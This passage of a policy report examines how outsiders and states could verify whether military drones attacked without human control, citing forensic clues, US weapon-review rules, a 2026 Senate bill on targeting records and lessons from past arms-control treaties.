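Inspections and sealed records both need the cooperation of the armed force under suspicion. Kallenborn looks for evidence that outsiders can collect without that cooperation. The case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, shows why such evidence is needed. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that the drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could use such technology.

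Reaction speed is one clue to whether a person ordered an attack. If a drone dives at a truck half a second after the truck leaves a tunnel, a person watching a video feed probably did not order the dive. A slow reaction proves little, since software can be programmed to delay. Even a fast reaction doesn't rule out human control, because someone may have programmed the drone the day before to attack trucks that leave that tunnel.

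The number of drones can also be a clue to whether humans were in control, because when hundreds attack together, each is unlikely to have its own operator. But they could be following routes that someone programmed in advance, which Kallenborn says has not worried arms controllers much. It would be more suspicious if the drones changed their behaviour together in response to an unexpected event.

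Drone wreckage provides the most detailed evidence, and it is plentiful because Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones. Investigators may recover flight logs, images and video. Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a drone has no means of receiving commands, though such a drone might instead have flown a fixed route to fixed coordinates. An AI chip is not conclusive evidence, because the drone may use it only for guidance after a human has chosen the target.

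Kallenborn treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence against autonomy. Mittelsteadt is more cautious about small drones, because an ordinary processor may be enough to make them autonomous. This caution seems justified, because armed forces lose small, cheap drones in the greatest numbers.

Forensic work has other limits. Investigators can often find reference data for a commercial drone, but not for a military one. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Because autonomy can be just a setting, a wreck may show that a drone could attack on its own without showing that it did.

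These clues are probably most useful as a reason to ask for records. Altmann also suggests that a challenge could be based on suspiciously fast reactions, or on swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. An innocent state could then answer with a sealed record of the attack.

### What an armed force can check about itself

An armed force can read its own code, test its own weapons and question its own operators. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that international humanitarian law already requires states to review each new weapon for legality before using it. But outsiders seldom see how states conduct these reviews. According to the NSCAI, the ICRC listed only eight countries that review their weapons and have shared the documents establishing the procedure.

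The US requires testing as well as a legal review. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes what Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous and many semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or get the operator's input. If the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

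Covered systems also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the armed forces field them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Recent laws require the department to notify Congress of any waiver and to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress is outside the armed forces but part of the state, so it may receive secrets that a foreign inspector never would.

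Such procedures let a force find out fairly reliably whether its weapon can attack without a human. They also let it measure how often the weapon stays within its limits, at least under test conditions. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cautions that models trained in one setting can fail without warning in another and still produce confident answers. A weapon that passed its tests in a desert may therefore need new tests before a force uses it in a city.

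Testing a weapon also provides little evidence about its operator. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in the machine's performance. They find that the US directive concentrates on the design stage and provides for direct control mainly when the weapon cannot complete an attack as the operator intended. A weapon could therefore do well in its tests even if its operators seldom think about its targets.

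The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Schiff introduced in June, would require records of the targeting data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough for a review after each attack. It would cover even weapons that use AI only to recommend targets, and it would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks.

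The reviewers would be Department of Defense staff with the necessary clearance, so the audit would be internal. The requirement does not mention proposals that operators rejected, but reviewers would need records of these to judge whether operators felt free to say no. The department could make its audit more credible by depositing the hash codes of its records with a court or a congressional committee. If someone altered the records later, for example after a strike caused a scandal, the change would then be detectable.

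### What past treaties suggest

In a project at Uppsala University, Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has the right to check what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only consult each other about concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has no oversight.

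Independent checks have also become rare. Seventeen agreements from the 1990s included them, but none from the 2000s did. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification is possible, but only when rivals feel vulnerable and still trust each other enough to make a deal.

A treaty can work without compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, none of which has such measures. The same may not be true of a ban on autonomous weapons. Armed forces could give up the other three without losing much military capability, but Gubrud and Altmann expect some autonomous weapons to be highly valuable, particularly against an enemy's major weapon systems. A state that suspected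 its rival of keeping such weapons would have a strong reason to keep its own.

Wan and colleagues suggest copying the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which began in 2007. A group of states left the consensus talks, agreed on a goal and a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, but the US, Russia and China are not among them. Russia and Ukraine have openly used cluster munitions since.

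A similar coalition could try out sealed records before any treaty on autonomous weapons exists. Altmann proposes using them first to build confidence, with a trusted intermediary that holds the hash codes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. The members would fit the boxes to their own drones and share a sample of the records with each other. They would learn how often the clocks disagree, how many boxes survive combat, and whether their own ministries hand over the records when asked, but they would learn nothing about American or Russian attacks.
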